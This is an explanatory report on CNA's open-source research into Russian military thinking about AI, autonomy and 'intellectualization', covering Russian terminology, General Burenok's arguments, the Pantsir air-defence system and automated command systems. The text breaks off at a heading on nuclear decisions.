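# CNA's research on Russian military thinking about AI and autonomy

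## What CNA studies and how it reads Russian military writing

CNA is a nonprofit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that works for the US Navy, other parts of the Defense Department and some civilian agencies. Its Russia Studies Program studies Russian military power and strategy, largely from public Russian-language sources. Since at least 2020 the program has followed Russian military thinking about artificial intelligence (AI), including what Russian authors call the "intellectualization" of armed struggle, meaning the wide introduction of AI that can do creative work usually left to people. The evidence is plentiful, but it is mostly text, such as journal articles, laws, speeches and press reports, so it is an imperfect guide to what an army at war can do.

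### CNA and its sponsors

CNA dates to 1942, when a group of civilian scientists began helping the U.S. Navy against German U-boats. Its military arm is now the Center for Naval Analyses, which CNA describes as a federally funded research and development center. Such a center has a long-term tie to a government sponsor and unusual access to that sponsor's data, and in return it must stay out of most commercial work. CNA says this is the Department of the Navy's only such center. The whole organisation employs more than 500 analysts. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the Navy requested about $50 million for the center for fiscal 2018, to cover all its subjects and not only Russia.

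CNA argues that this arrangement lets its analysts challenge accepted views more easily than civil servants or junior officers can. But its customer is still the military that would have to fight Russia, which gives CNA a good reason to understand Russia accurately and perhaps also to assume the most serious version of Russian ambitions.

### The Soviet precedent

CNA (2025) traces its open-source work on Russia to studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. The most famous result came in the following decade. Bradford Dismukes, who managed the team, recalls in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2018) that US Navy planners assumed Soviet submarines would attack Atlantic shipping in a third world war, as German submarines had in earlier wars. By 1970 CNA was reporting that the Soviet navy gave this task a low priority. By 1973 it had concluded that the fleet's main job was most probably to guard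 its own missile submarines in "bastions", protected waters close to the Soviet coast.

Much of the evidence came from 11 articles that Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, published in its monthly journal in 1972 and 1973. Gorshkov praised the British admiral John Jellicoe for holding his fleet back in the First World War, a decision Soviet historians had condemned for forty years. James McConnell of CNA took this reversal to mean that the Soviet navy also planned to keep its missile submarines out of the first nuclear strikes, as a strategic reserve. The Office of Naval Intelligence rejected this reading until 1980, when secret intelligence confirmed it.

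Dismukes took part in the events he describes and calls himself a cheerleader for open-source analysis, so his account warrants some skepticism. But he quotes a deputy director of the naval intelligence office who conceded in 2007 that CNA's people had spent nearly fifteen years telling the Navy it was wrong.

Soviet censorship helped the analysts because a central office vetted everything that appeared in public. Authors repeated the same formulas, so even a small departure from one could be a signal. Knowing Russian also helped. *Zashchita* and *oborona* both translate as "defense", and McConnell's interpretation depended on the difference between them. Knowing Russian is still an advantage, but departures from the common line are much weaker evidence today. Russian officers now disagree with one another in print, so a departure may reflect only its author's opinion.

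### The people and the publications on AI

Four analysts are most important to CNA's work on AI. Jeffrey Edmonds was a military analyst at the CIA and then director for Russia on the National Security Council, according to the Wilson Center. Samuel Bendett, an adviser to CNA, specialises in uncrewed systems and military AI, according to CSIS's *Samuel Bendett*. Anya Fink studied Russian military writing on escalation at the research organisation RAND before joining CNA, according to the European Leadership Network's *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink*. By April 2026 Fink was working for the US Congress's research service. Michael Kofman directed the Russia Studies Program before moving to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2023, according to Carnegie's *Michael Kofman*.

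All four have also published under their own names elsewhere, and CNA's *Russia Studies Program* lists dozens of staff articles from outlets such as *War on the Rocks* and *Defense One*. Those articles are the authors' own work, not CNA findings, even where their subject and evidence overlap with CNA's.

The AI project began with a newsletter issued every two weeks. In July 2020, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) grouped recent Russian-language reports under headings such as governance, the military, business and education. The analysts summarised each report and often added a short judgement. An issue from October 2021, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), is a fair example. One item, based on a story in the newspaper *Izvestiya*, covered a new five-year training course for officers who would command drone units. Another covered a plan by the space agency Roscosmos to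 study robot guards for its facilities. CNA inferred from the budget of 564,500 rubles, about $7,500, that nobody was developing the robots yet. The analysts also noted that the agency's director had promised a future space station with intelligence "at the highest level" without explaining how it would use AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), the main work, drew on more than twenty newsletters. Eight people spent a year writing it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon office in charge of bringing AI into the US forces. It is more than 220 pages long and covers Russian law, state companies, universities, private firms and foreign partnerships as well as the armed forces. CNA's web page for the project describes it as the first major US study of its kind. Overall, it concluded that Russia might not drive AI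 innovation but did give priority to investing in AI and exploiting it. Edmonds and colleagues found that Russian officials and experts broadly agreed that AI was essential to the armed forces' future, but were still debating whether a human operator must stay in the decision cycle.

The team published two more works in September 2022, half a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The first, on 8 September, was a special issue of the newsletter, CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022). It contains three articles in English: a forecast of future conflicts, a proposal for defence against drones, and a survey of how law might regulate military AI. Readers without Russian can use it to check CNA's interpretations against whole texts. The second, a week later, was CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a short retrospective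 subtitled "A Year's Reflection", in which the analysts looked back at their 2021 judgements.

### The Russian institutions behind the texts

The General Staff is the central planning and command body of the Russian armed forces. Officers and military scientists debate future war in its professional journal, *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*). The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has its own money, laboratories and newspaper, *Red Star*. Chatham House (2021), the London institute, described a network of research and development organisations that the ministry had built over several years, and quoted Sergey Shoigu, then defence minister, calling for AI in the weapons that will shape the future forces.

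The Advanced Research Foundation is a state body that backs experimental defence technology, roughly like the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Its best-known ground robot is Marker, a modular vehicle that can carry different weapons and uses neural networks to process its camera footage. CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (July 2022) names the foundation as Marker's main developer.

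The ministry also has a department for AI. Alexander Osadchuk, the head of its innovation directorate, announced the new department on 17 August 2022 at the Army 2022 arms show, the defence news site C4ISRNET (2022) reported. CNA expected it to bring together AI research then scattered among the ministry's own departments, research institutes and defence companies. Two years later the department still existed, and Vasily Yelistratov was its first known chief. He told the Army-2024 forum that AI let Russian armoured vehicles operate without a crew, according to www1.ru's *Russia ahead of the West in introducing AI into military equipment* (2024). The headline is typical of the official tone. Yelistratov did not say how many such vehicles exist or whether any have been used in combat.

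### What a Russian text is evidence of

For the 2021 report, Edmonds and colleagues drew on legal documents, official statements, manufacturers' product information, military journals, conference proceedings and individual publications. They acknowledged that many of the Russians who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it, and they consulted CNA's own AI specialists to judge what some of the claims meant technically. They also acknowledged that the mix of sources varied by chapter, with the government chapter able to use official documents and the military chapter relying more on Russian news reports.

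That last admission matters because Russian news about weapons often comes straight from the ministry or the manufacturer. The 7 September 2022 issue of CNA's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), repeats a claim in *Red Star* that artillery can strike a target only minutes after a drone sights it. In the same issue, the analysts reported on a new light drone whose maker said it was 90% Russian, and noted that the company had not described the other 10%. CNA marks such statements as claims but usually has no means of testing them.

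Journal articles raise a different difficulty, because even those by senior officers may not show what the army is doing. The lead article in the translated special issue appeared in *Military Thought* in 2022 and was written by a lieutenant general, a major general and a reserve colonel. CNA judged that it "reflects much of the thinking among Russian military writers today". CNA dates the article to after the invasion of Ukraine, yet it reported a consensus among military experts that large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030. Russian doctrine reserves the term "large-scale war" for wars between coalitions or major powers, so the statement is less mistaken than it seems, but readers could not have worked out from it what the army was doing in Ukraine that year.

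The officers also wrote at length about Western states. They wrote that a state that leads in high technology builds a complex system for commanding its forces, and that the more complex the system is, the more weak points it has. It is unclear from the article whether they meant this as a description of the United States, advice on how to attack it, or a warning about Russia's own plans.

An article in *Military Thought* is good evidence that officers of some standing consider an idea worth arguing for. The General Staff then has to adopt the idea and the ministry has to pay for it before it becomes policy. Turning that policy into a capability requires industry to build something that works and troops to learn to use it. Most proposals in any army's journals probably never become capabilities. Even a signed state document can leave military plans unclear. In the Congressional Research Service's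 *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Fink noted that Russia had broadened its declared conditions for nuclear use in 2024, and that it remained unknown how the military would turn this into plans.

Gorshkov's articles did disclose real plans, but he commanded the fleet he was writing about, and even so the analysts could not be sure how to interpret them. In *Admiral Gorshkov on 'Navies in War and Peace'*, Weinland, MacGwire and McConnell considered whether the series revealed an internal debate over the navy's missions. The bastion theory was strong because it fit the navy's behaviour. Dismukes points out that the Soviet navy had never held a big exercise against shipping, and that half the standard torpedo load of its diesel submarines was for use against other submarines. Russian military writing about AI needs the same kind of support from exercises, purchases, footage or wreckage.

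Since 2022 such support has become harder to find. Within weeks of the invasion, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and soon stopped publishing detailed trade statistics. Foreign partners such as Samsung and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew, along with outsiders who knew Russian laboratories at first hand. Bondar (2026) worked under similar conditions in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russian strategies name AI and unmanned systems as priorities at every level, but mostly in civilian or dual-use terms, and CSIS, the Washington institute that published the study, acknowledges limited visibility.

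One new source did open up when Russian defence experts began moving their discussions to the messaging service Telegram, which CNA's July 2022 newsletter described. One of them, the magazine editor Viktor Murakhovsky, proposed giving every tank its own expendable small drones. Such posts appear sooner and are franker than journal articles, but they are less closely connected to the people who make decisions.

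### Ukraine as a test of the method

The September 2022 retrospective was a hard test of the method, because Russia was by then fighting the kind of war its theorists had written about. Before the invasion, Russian planners had strongly emphasized AI for decision-making and data analysis. CNA's analysts searched open sources on the fighting and found no use of AI or machine learning by Russian forces, but they noted that AI is hard to spot because it lacks the usual visual indicators.

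The caveat is important, though it takes up only one sentence. The analysts also reported a lack of Russian combat ground robots in Ukraine. That finding deserves some confidence because soldiers on both sides film the battlefield, and an armed robot is hard to miss. Battlefield footage wouldn't show a program that sorts intelligence inside a headquarters, so if open sources show no sign of one, it may not exist or it may be in use out of public view.

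Official statements did not help much. That August, Yelistratov told the state news agency TASS (2022) that the AI department was using combat experience from Ukraine to make weapons "more efficient and smarter". This means the department was receiving information from the front, but it does not show that any AI had been sent there.

CNA then forecast a "bleak" outlook for AI and autonomy in Russia. Its analysts say the retrospective is not a sourced document, but the grounds for the forecast are clear enough. Sanctions had cut off Western hardware and software, and specialists were leaving the country in large numbers. Both trends were real, and open sources are good at tracking them. The forecast was weaker in inferring a struggling army from a struggling technology sector. In the same paper, the analysts described Russian volunteers delivering commercial Chinese drones to the front and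 training soldiers to fly them, which already bypassed domestic industry. Later evidence of AI-guided drones has made the outlook appear less bleak, and by 2026 Bondar found Russia moving step by step toward autonomous decision-making at the front line.

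## Automation, digitization and the "intellectualization" of armed struggle

Whether Russia has used AI in Ukraine depends partly on what counts as AI, and Russian officers disagree about that. Their journals use the terms automation, digitization and intellectualization for military uses of computers. The terms mean different things, but writers often don't distinguish them clearly, so a weapon announced as "intelligent" may be able to learn or may merely contain a computer.

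### The three terms

Automation, the oldest of the three ideas, means that a machine carries out steps its designers fixed in advance, as when a computer plots an aircraft's course from radar readings. Digitization means introducing information technology, such as data links, shared databases and electronic maps, widely into the forces. It can leave every decision with officers, who get their information faster. Intellectualization goes further by giving software some of the creative work that people used to do.

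Digitization and intellectualization have no official Russian definitions, so CNA drew on military writing to define them in its 2021 report. The broader of the two definitions it found for intellectualization appears to come from a 2020 article in *Military Thought* by O.V. Maslenikov and co-authors. It covers the widespread introduction of AI that can perform "creative functions that are traditionally considered the prerogative of a person". In CNA's translation, these are functions that a person perceives as "reasonable", which is probably a translation of *razumnyi*, a word that can also mean "intelligent". If so, software counts as AI when people think its work looks intelligent, a standard that changes over time. Route-planning software might have met it in 1990, but few people would call it creative now.

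The other version dates from 2008 and is narrower. It refers to "intelligent" systems that human experts create, with the contents stored in databases beforehand, to make information processing more efficient. Engineers would call this an expert system, in which specialists write down what they know as rules and the computer applies them to each new case without adding any of its own. According to Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, the most developed Russian automated control systems, which handle information for commanders, are of this kind. Russia therefore intellectualized part of its command network some time ago by the 2008 description, though it may hardly have begun by the 2020 definition.

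Russian authors also disagree about how far the process can go. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Buravlev and Vetoshkin argue that AI cannot replace the human intellect, because the intellect has spiritual, moral and ethical sides as well as a cognitive one.

It is also unclear whether intellectualization follows digitization or is part of it. Maslenikov and co-authors call it "an important component of digitization" in their title. Samuel Bendett's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS rather than by CNA, instead describes "intellectualized" warfare as the natural next stage after today's "digital" combat technology, with AI analysing data and advising operators and commanders. Bendett calls this stage "impending", so Russia had not reached it by 2024. The distinction could affect what officials report as progress,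 because if AI is a component of digitization, they can present new servers and data links as a step towards it.

### General Burenok's test

Major General Vasily Burenok tried to draw a firmer distinction in *Military Thought* in April 2021. Burenok, a reserve officer, was president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and had earlier run the 46th Central Research Institute, which studies weapons development and procurement for the MOD. Fink (2021) reviewed the article in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, for the NATO Defense College. Fink, who then worked at CNA but wrote in a personal capacity, considered Burenok an exception in a country with much breathless coverage of AI weapons and little serious analysis.

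Burenok began by complaining that it had become fashionable for journalists and military authors to apply the term AI to automated control systems, or to any object with a little simple programming in it. He thought this could lead Russia away from real AI, which is far harder to build than even the most complex control system. He had spent years on weapons procurement, and his worry seems practical, since a ministry that accepts simple algorithms as AI will probably get nothing more advanced.

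Burenok held that a computer has AI if it can make decisions under serious uncertainty, using mixed and incomplete information, in a changing situation. It must also teach itself and adapt, even reprogramming itself for situations its designers did not provide for. He compared this to how a person decides, but he did not want a machine with a person's range. He expected military AI to stay with narrow tasks, because a system for many tasks would take too much labour to build and would work less efficiently. General-purpose language models have since weakened that argument.

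Burenok's test for AI is stricter than ordinary usage. Engineers usually train a neural network before they install it and then leave it unchanged until the next update. Such a network may recognise a tank from an angle that wasn't in its training data, which is a decision under uncertainty, but it doesn't learn from its mistakes in the field. Most engineers would call it AI, though it arguably meets only part of Burenok's test.

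Burenok listed nine areas of military use for AI, and only one of them, robots with various levels of autonomy, involves machines that might fire weapons. AI could also monitor the condition of equipment and buildings to prevent accidents, plan repairs and deliveries of spare parts, and help designers develop future weapons by reading large amounts of technical documentation. It could combine reconnaissance from many sources into one picture of the combat zone, forecast political events and enemy behaviour, and draft orders as conditions change. The remaining areas are cyberattack and cyberdefence, and propaganda with the help of bots.

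Five problems stood in the way, in Russia and elsewhere:

1. **Understanding world politics.** Developers need methods for turning political, military, technical and psychological knowledge into a form that a computer can use to spot threats and suggest how to counter them or reduce tension.
2. **Modelling how people reason.** Researchers have to work out how people draw conclusions from mixed information in war, and then write programs that do the same.
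3. **Talking to people.** The system must understand ordinary language, including loosely worded orders from someone whose life is in danger.
4. **Planning and controlling combat.** Its algorithms must combine stored knowledge with a constant flow of new data on the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the water.
5. **Learning on the job.** The system must keep training while it works, and build general skills from what it has done.

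Fink found the list daunting and expected the solutions to take a long time. The list also fits poorly with Burenok's own view that self-learning is the mark of real AI, since only the fifth problem is plainly about self-learning. Putting knowledge into formal categories and writing out human reasoning as programs are how engineers build expert systems, the kind of software the 2008 description covers. Modern machine learning mostly skips this work and finds patterns in examples. Outside the armed forces, language models have gone a long way towards solving the third problem.

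### A hard case: the Pantsir

The Pantsir is a Russian air defence vehicle that carries missiles and guns. *The Pantsyr System* (2025), from the Russian state arms group Rostec, dates the design to 1994 and praises the vehicle's ability to work on its own. CNA reports that the Pantsir purportedly uses AI to find targets, rank them by threat and recommend the best way to defeat them. The claim comes from a July 2020 story in *Izvestiya*. The newspaper was also the source for C4 Defence's *Artificial Intelligence in Air Defence* (2018), which covers the first test of a control system with "elements" of AI that can be linked to the Pantsir. That system sorts targets by type, threat level, speed, altitude and direction, then advises the commander which weapons to use.

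A programmer could write the rules for all of this in advance. Suppose the radar shows a cruise missile 12 kilometres away, flying at 240 metres per second, and a drone 4 kilometres away, flying at 40. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds and the drone in 100, so a rule that ranks targets by arrival time puts the missile first. A second rule can pick guns for close targets and missiles for distant ones. The machine may do this faster than any officer, and may fire without an operator's approval, but it is still automated rather than intelligent. The same is true of a landmine, which also needs no operator.

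Now suppose that the drone stops and hovers. It has no arrival time, so the rule treats it as harmless, although it may be directing artillery at the Pantsir. An intellectualized system would have to work out from patchy radar, camera and radio data that the drone is probably a spotter. After several such attacks, it would have to connect hovering drones with the shelling that follows and change its own ranking without a programmer. A neural network trained on recordings to recognise spotter drones would fall between the two, because it could judge an unclear case but not revise what it had learned.

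The published descriptions fit the automated version. They do not rule out a trained network in the part that identifies targets, where fixed rules work worst, but the phrase "elements of AI" could refer to either fixed rules or a trained network. Under the 2008 description, the Pantsir would count as intellectualized if air defence experts had supplied its rules. The public reports do not show that it meets Burenok's test.

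Better software would also not have solved the Pantsir's most basic problem with small drones, because no method can rank a drone that the radar has missed. In a July 2022 article that Edmonds and colleagues published in translation, two Russian officers wrote that existing radars could not reliably detect small, slow, low-flying targets. They added that air defence missiles and shells often failed to hit such drones.

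### Why the idea appeals to Russian strategists

Russian interest in military AI grew out of older worries about getting and using battlefield information. The Soviet army had great firepower but, as CNA recounts, had trouble seeing the battlefield, and poor reconnaissance hurt Russian forces again in the 2008 war with Georgia. Russian officers also studied how US forces connected sensors, commanders and weapons in one network, and many concluded that the side with better information wins. Sensors and satellites now produce far more data than a staff can read, and AI could sort it in time.

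Information dominance also means denying information to the enemy. Russian theorists write of "disorganizing" an opponent so that its commanders can't keep up with events, an idea that began in electronic warfare and spread to other kinds of attack. Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021) lists information superiority and technologies for crippling enemy command and communications among Russia's priorities in military AI. In the June 2022 article that CNA translated, three senior officers wrote that a side must win complete information superiority before the fighting starts and then paralyse the enemy's command at lightning speed. They expected AI to provide the necessary speed and accuracy, and called this "the reality of tomorrow". When the article was published, Ukraine's command had survived Russia's opening attack and was directing the country's defence.

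The fear of a sudden American attack is just as important. Russian officers concluded from the US campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan that the United States cripples an opponent early with large numbers of precision weapons fired from aircraft and ships. Russia cannot strike back in the same way and has relied on dense air defences. Its strategists hope AI can help these defences cope with many weapons arriving at different speeds and heights, and some say only AI could react in time to hypersonic missiles.

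This thinking reflects a nuclear scenario in which the United States first attacks Russia's leaders, command posts and nuclear forces with precision weapons and cyber operations, then uses missile defences to stop most of the remaining warheads. If the warheads that got through could not do unacceptable damage, Washington might have a reason to strike first. CNA calls Moscow's view of US attack and missile defence capabilities "hyperbolic", but Russia's planners act on that view, so better warning and faster assessment are valuable to them whether or not the United States would ever try such an attack.

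Rivalry is another motive. CSIS's *In the Shadow of Ukraine* found that Russian military thinkers expect the United States to remain Russia's main enemy for the foreseeable future. CNA reports that Russian strategists worry about Chinese technology as well as American, and suggests that they see fully autonomous weapons as inevitable because of where they think the two countries are heading. Burenok named both countries as leaders in a new technological race, but he described only American programmes and avoided comparing them with Russia's. CNAS (2023) adds a political motive. Vladimir Putin ties Russia's sovereignty and its place in the world to success in AI, and since the invasion officials have increasingly spoken of "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western imports.

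AI also looks like a cheap way for Russia to catch up. Puranen and Kukkola cite Western scholars, among them Katarzyna Zysk, who think Russia hopes to use it asymmetrically, to get around Western strengths that it cannot afford to match. Russian authors seldom say this so directly, but some of their estimates suggest similar hopes. Puranen and Kukkola cite Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's academy, among others, for the view that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, a range so wide that it seems to reflect hope more than measurement.

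### Has the idea changed doctrine?

Intellectualization now at least appears in official documents. In July 2022 the MOD adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. CNAS counts it among the main guides to the ministry's work in this field. Changing how generals plan to fight is harder, and CNA's latest evidence suggests that this has not happened.

In August 2025 Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez published a CNA study of Russian thinking about conventional war after three years of fighting in Ukraine. They worked mainly from leading military journals such as *Military Thought*, but also used official doctrine, think tank publications and military reporting in the central newspapers. The study covers combined arms operations (tanks, infantry and artillery fighting together), surface warfare at sea and the struggle for control of the air. The researchers found that Russian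 strategic and operational concepts had barely changed, even though Russian forces had failed badly in all three areas. Most Russian military thinkers even took the war as proof of their earlier conclusions.

The study describes this attitude as a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism". Russian writers show the bias when they insist that the concepts were sound and blame failure on commanders who planned and applied them poorly, and on a level of Western aid to Ukraine that nobody foresaw. They show the fetishism when they propose AI, a new generation of drones and some tactical changes as the remedy. On land, for example, they admit that tanks and infantry can no longer break through, because drones and other sensors detect every concentration of troops and precise fire follows. They propose to enlarge the army and suppress the enemy's sensors and weapons so that tanks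 can break through again, with AI helping to make the old concept work.

The charge is harsh but well supported, though Russian thinking may be less rigid than it looks in the journals. Under Russia's wartime censorship law, an officer who thinks the doctrine is wrong has good reason to blame its execution instead.

Evidence of what the army does, rather than what its theorists write, points to more change. SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War* (2025), a guest report for a Stockholm centre on Eastern Europe, describes fundamental changes in how Russia organises its forces and conducts operations. It says they came about partly because Russia had imagined a different war after watching the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, whereas in Ukraine the two armies have roughly equal technology. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* falls between SCEEUS and CNA, forecasting that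 by 2030 Russia will combine parts of its pre-2022 structure with its wartime adaptations. An army can change a great deal in practice while its theorists defend the old plan, but their theory can still do harm. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, Russia's leaders link their analysis of future war to the weapons they buy and the forces they build.

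In *On the Prospects for the Development of Weapons, Military and Special Equipment* (2024), Burenok used open sources to study how different weapons had performed in the war and what new equipment would therefore need. He focused on hardware, which is where CNA says Russian writers look for answers.

Puranen and Kukkola reach a conclusion close to CNA's using a different method. They collected Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024, sorted its references to AI into themes and reduced these to a few "core assumptions" for each country. The Russian assumptions connect AI with command, robots, asymmetry, information superiority, a leap in military power, nuclear stability and national sovereignty. Most of these concerns are older than the current interest in AI. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that the many Russian authors who call AI revolutionary still treat it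 in practice as a new capability within an older picture of war.

Puranen and Kukkola differ from CNA on how the invasion affected Russian military thinking. They write that before 2022 some Russian theorists had come to see armed force as less central to war than information and other indirect means, and that the invasion turned attention back, at least for a time, to winning large conventional wars. One Russian author has called it a "watershed war" that contradicted earlier theory. CNA found no such break. Its study is better suited to the question because it compared wartime writing with prewar ideas, while Puranen and Kukkola pooled texts from the eight years before the invasion with texts from less than three years after it. Zysk's argument is easier to reconcile with CNA's, because someone who sees AI as an inexpensive way around Western strength has little reason to rethink the operations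 it is supposed to improve.

Russian thinking looks cautious compared with Chinese thinking. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized" warfare to replace the present "informatized" form, which relies on sensors, networks and precision weapons. The idea also has official standing outside academia, because the army and Communist Party leadership officially define the form of warfare, and the defence strategies of 2015 and 2019 both mention the coming change. In *The New Evolution of Warfare* (Liu 2023), Colonel Liu Xiaoguang of the Chinese army's training centre treats the shift as inevitable. Two Chinese scholars cited by Puranen and Kukkola expect AI to handle routine work such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, and drone swarms to fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s. In a distant last phase, AI would command whole formations.

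Chinese authors also expect AI to break up traditional units and to merge with commanders in a "hybrid intelligence". Russian authors say little about reorganising units and mostly give AI a supporting role in command. Chinese writers see a chance to leap ahead of the United States, whereas Russians more often see a threat. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that some of this may reflect the difference between a rising power and one defending its position. Russia's growing dependence on Chinese technology could bring the two closer, probably on Chinese terms, but Puranen and Kukkola expect Russian traditionalism and pride in being a great power to hinder this.

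## AI in command, control and decision support

Russian planners mostly expect to bring AI into headquarters by adding it to automated control systems (ACS), computer systems that Soviet engineers began building in the 1950s alongside the missile programme. Luzin, in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, writes that versions for aircraft, ships and ground forces appeared between the 1960s and the 1980s. The army had few of them and lacked the communications, reconnaissance and precision weapons that make them useful, so it did not rely on them in its campaigns for two decades after the Soviet collapse. In the 2010s, Russia built most of the networks that are now supposed to carry AI.

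### The automated control system

Russia's military encyclopedia defines an ACS as a system that automates functions of commanding troops or weapons, such as the "collection, processing, storage and delivery of information". The listed functions do not include making decisions. A shared database with a map display could meet this definition without using AI.

CNA's 2021 report describes an overarching system, the "ACS of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation", that covers many separate systems. It is reportedly based on Akatsiya-M, which gives commanders at the operational level (between single battles and the war as a whole) a current picture of the fighting. CNA cites a December 2020 ministry announcement that one motorised rifle division had moved to the new equipment, and adds that upgrades were continuing elsewhere.

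CNA thought the Russian system might resemble Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the US plan to connect the sensors of all the services so that commanders can act sooner. JADC2 relies on cloud computing, and CNA thought the Russian system probably would too. In 2019 the head of the MOD's information systems department had said that the forces were moving to cloud computing, supported by smaller "fog" computing nearer the user and by tools for searching large amounts of unsorted data. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because JADC2 was also still a concept.

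Luzin describes the equipment in service less favorably. Russian systems were still poorly compatible with one another, and paperwork slowed the handling of classified information. The ministry's main institute for this work was advertising for a researcher in applied mathematics and control systems at 30,000 to 40,000 rubles a month, or about $400 to $540.

### From the national centre to the cockpit

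The National Defence Management Centre in Moscow is at the top of the command network. Its mission is to direct the armed forces centrally and to analyse the military and political situation abroad and the social and political situation at home. The centre purportedly uses AI to sort reports on Russian units, the nuclear forces and events around the world. CNA suspects that Russia's leaders also want it to watch for domestic unrest, an inference from the mission statement and from Moscow's fear of foreign-backed revolutions.

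In December 2019 Defence Minister Sergey Shoigu said that Russia had built a system to predict wars. Using Yugoslavia as an example, he said staff would enter how many ships, aircraft and missiles had gathered there before the bombing and at what times of day things had happened. If similar numbers appeared in another region, the system would act as an "alarm clock". He said it also recommended a response, based on earlier mistakes.

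CNA was doubtful about the idea and compared it with KAIROS, a DARPA project that tries to give computers "schemas", the story-like patterns people use to recognise what kind of event is unfolding. Earlier AI systems either failed to match such patterns to real events or needed too much manual training to be practical. CNA found nothing like a schema in the Russian reports, and little about how the system codes past conflicts or learns from mistakes.

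A simpler objection is that such an alarm could also be wrong most of the time. If thirty build-ups since 1999 had looked like the one around Yugoslavia, and three had ended in war, an alarm based on counts of ships and aircraft would have gone off thirty times and been wrong twenty-seven times. Improving it would require information about what the governments involved intended, which intelligence services have always found hard to discover.

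Luzin warns that the national centre may end up with more information than it can handle, because a network that lets Moscow see everything also tempts junior officers to pass every decision upwards. When Russian peacekeepers left their base in the Volga region for Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, the centre directly managed their journey to the airfield.

At the operational level, CNA's main example is a June 2019 exercise in which Russian forces defended Crimea against a simulated surprise attack by 70 cruise missiles. An ACS connected S-400 long-range air defence batteries and Pantsir vehicles with radar units, aircraft and the Black Sea forces. Without such a link, two batteries may fire at the same missile while another gets through. The military said the design drew on lessons from Syria. The accounts of success come from the Russian press and describe only a simulated attack.

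Human operators ran the system, but CNA said the ministry expected a future version to find targets and distribute missile strikes without human intervention. Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021) presented this planned autonomy as the main contrast with JADC2. The evidence for the plan is thin, because CNA's source is an *Izvestiya* story from August 2020 whose headline concerns Tornado rocket launchers and Iskander ballistic missiles. The plan may have had nothing to do with the air defences in Crimea.

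CNA's tactical example is the Su-35S, a heavy fighter. Several onboard computers combine separate streams of information into one display and give the pilot what the Russians call "intellectual support" in finding targets and manoeuvring. The system reportedly allowed more sorties a day in Syria by shortening pre-flight preparation and reducing pilot fatigue. These claims come from the manufacturer's website and a Russian defence blog. Such a display would help a pilot, but software following fixed rules could produce it.

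### Burenok's argument about commanding troops

In all these examples a person still gives the orders. General Burenok, whose strict test for AI would probably exclude most of these systems, gave reasons for this in a 2021 article. According to Fink's summary, he thought algorithms were easier to build for weapons than for commanding forces, because a weapon has a much narrower task. A commander, he argued, has to deal with incomplete information about a complicated whole, and situations in war do not repeat themselves, so writing algorithms for every case is practically impossible. Automation had therefore remained "only a tool for preparing the initial information" for a commander's decision.

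The contrast with weapons holds up well. CNA lists five new nuclear weapons from Vladimir Putin's 2018 announcement, and in all five the AI or autonomy is in the guidance. Burenok could have added that a weapon's designer can see whether it hit or missed, while an order to retreat may look wrong for a week and then save an army. Still, this is only a difference of degree, because guided weapons also face decoys and jamming that their designers did not foresee.

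Burenok's premise that situations never repeat is less clearly true. Whole battles don't repeat, but many tasks within them do. A gunner whose shell lands 80 metres short has much the same problem as yesterday, and a staff officer who must move fuel to six battalions has probably done it before. The premise is a good reason not to automate a general's job, but many jobs in a general's headquarters are more repetitive.

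The weakest step in Burenok's argument is from "situations do not repeat" to "no algorithm can cover them". This holds for fixed rules. But most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and computers still beat every human player because they can judge positions they have never seen. Learning systems can also handle unfamiliar images and text. Burenok's own test for AI requires this ability, so his argument applies to automation as he understood it but does not rule out AI. He also qualified his claim with "so far". Puranen and Kukkola cite other Russian military authors who claim outright that AI can make decisions in the uncertainty of war, but these claims do not show that it can.

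Learning systems face a different problem, a lack of examples. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are known and both sides see the whole board. Armies fight few wars, and the enemy hides and changes its methods. Burenok and two co-authors had made a related point in 2018, arguing that a shortage of training data kept AI from finding resourceful, high-risk solutions. Simulated campaigns could supply more data, and Luzin thinks algorithms that calculate a campaign's basic parameters are within Russia's reach. But a simulation contains its designers' beliefs about the enemy. A Russian one built in 2021 might well have assumed that Ukraine's command would collapse early, and a machine trained on it would have learned to plan for that. So Burenok's argument, as worded, doesn't apply to learning systems, but they still face much of the same difficulty.

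His conclusion also understates the influence of preparing information. If software selects five of 200 reports to show a commander, it has already ruled out some of the decisions the commander might have made. Luzin warns that officers may follow a machine's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility, a risk Russian military theorists know about. Officers may also ignore the machine because they think its designers have no battlefield experience.

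### Nuclear decisions

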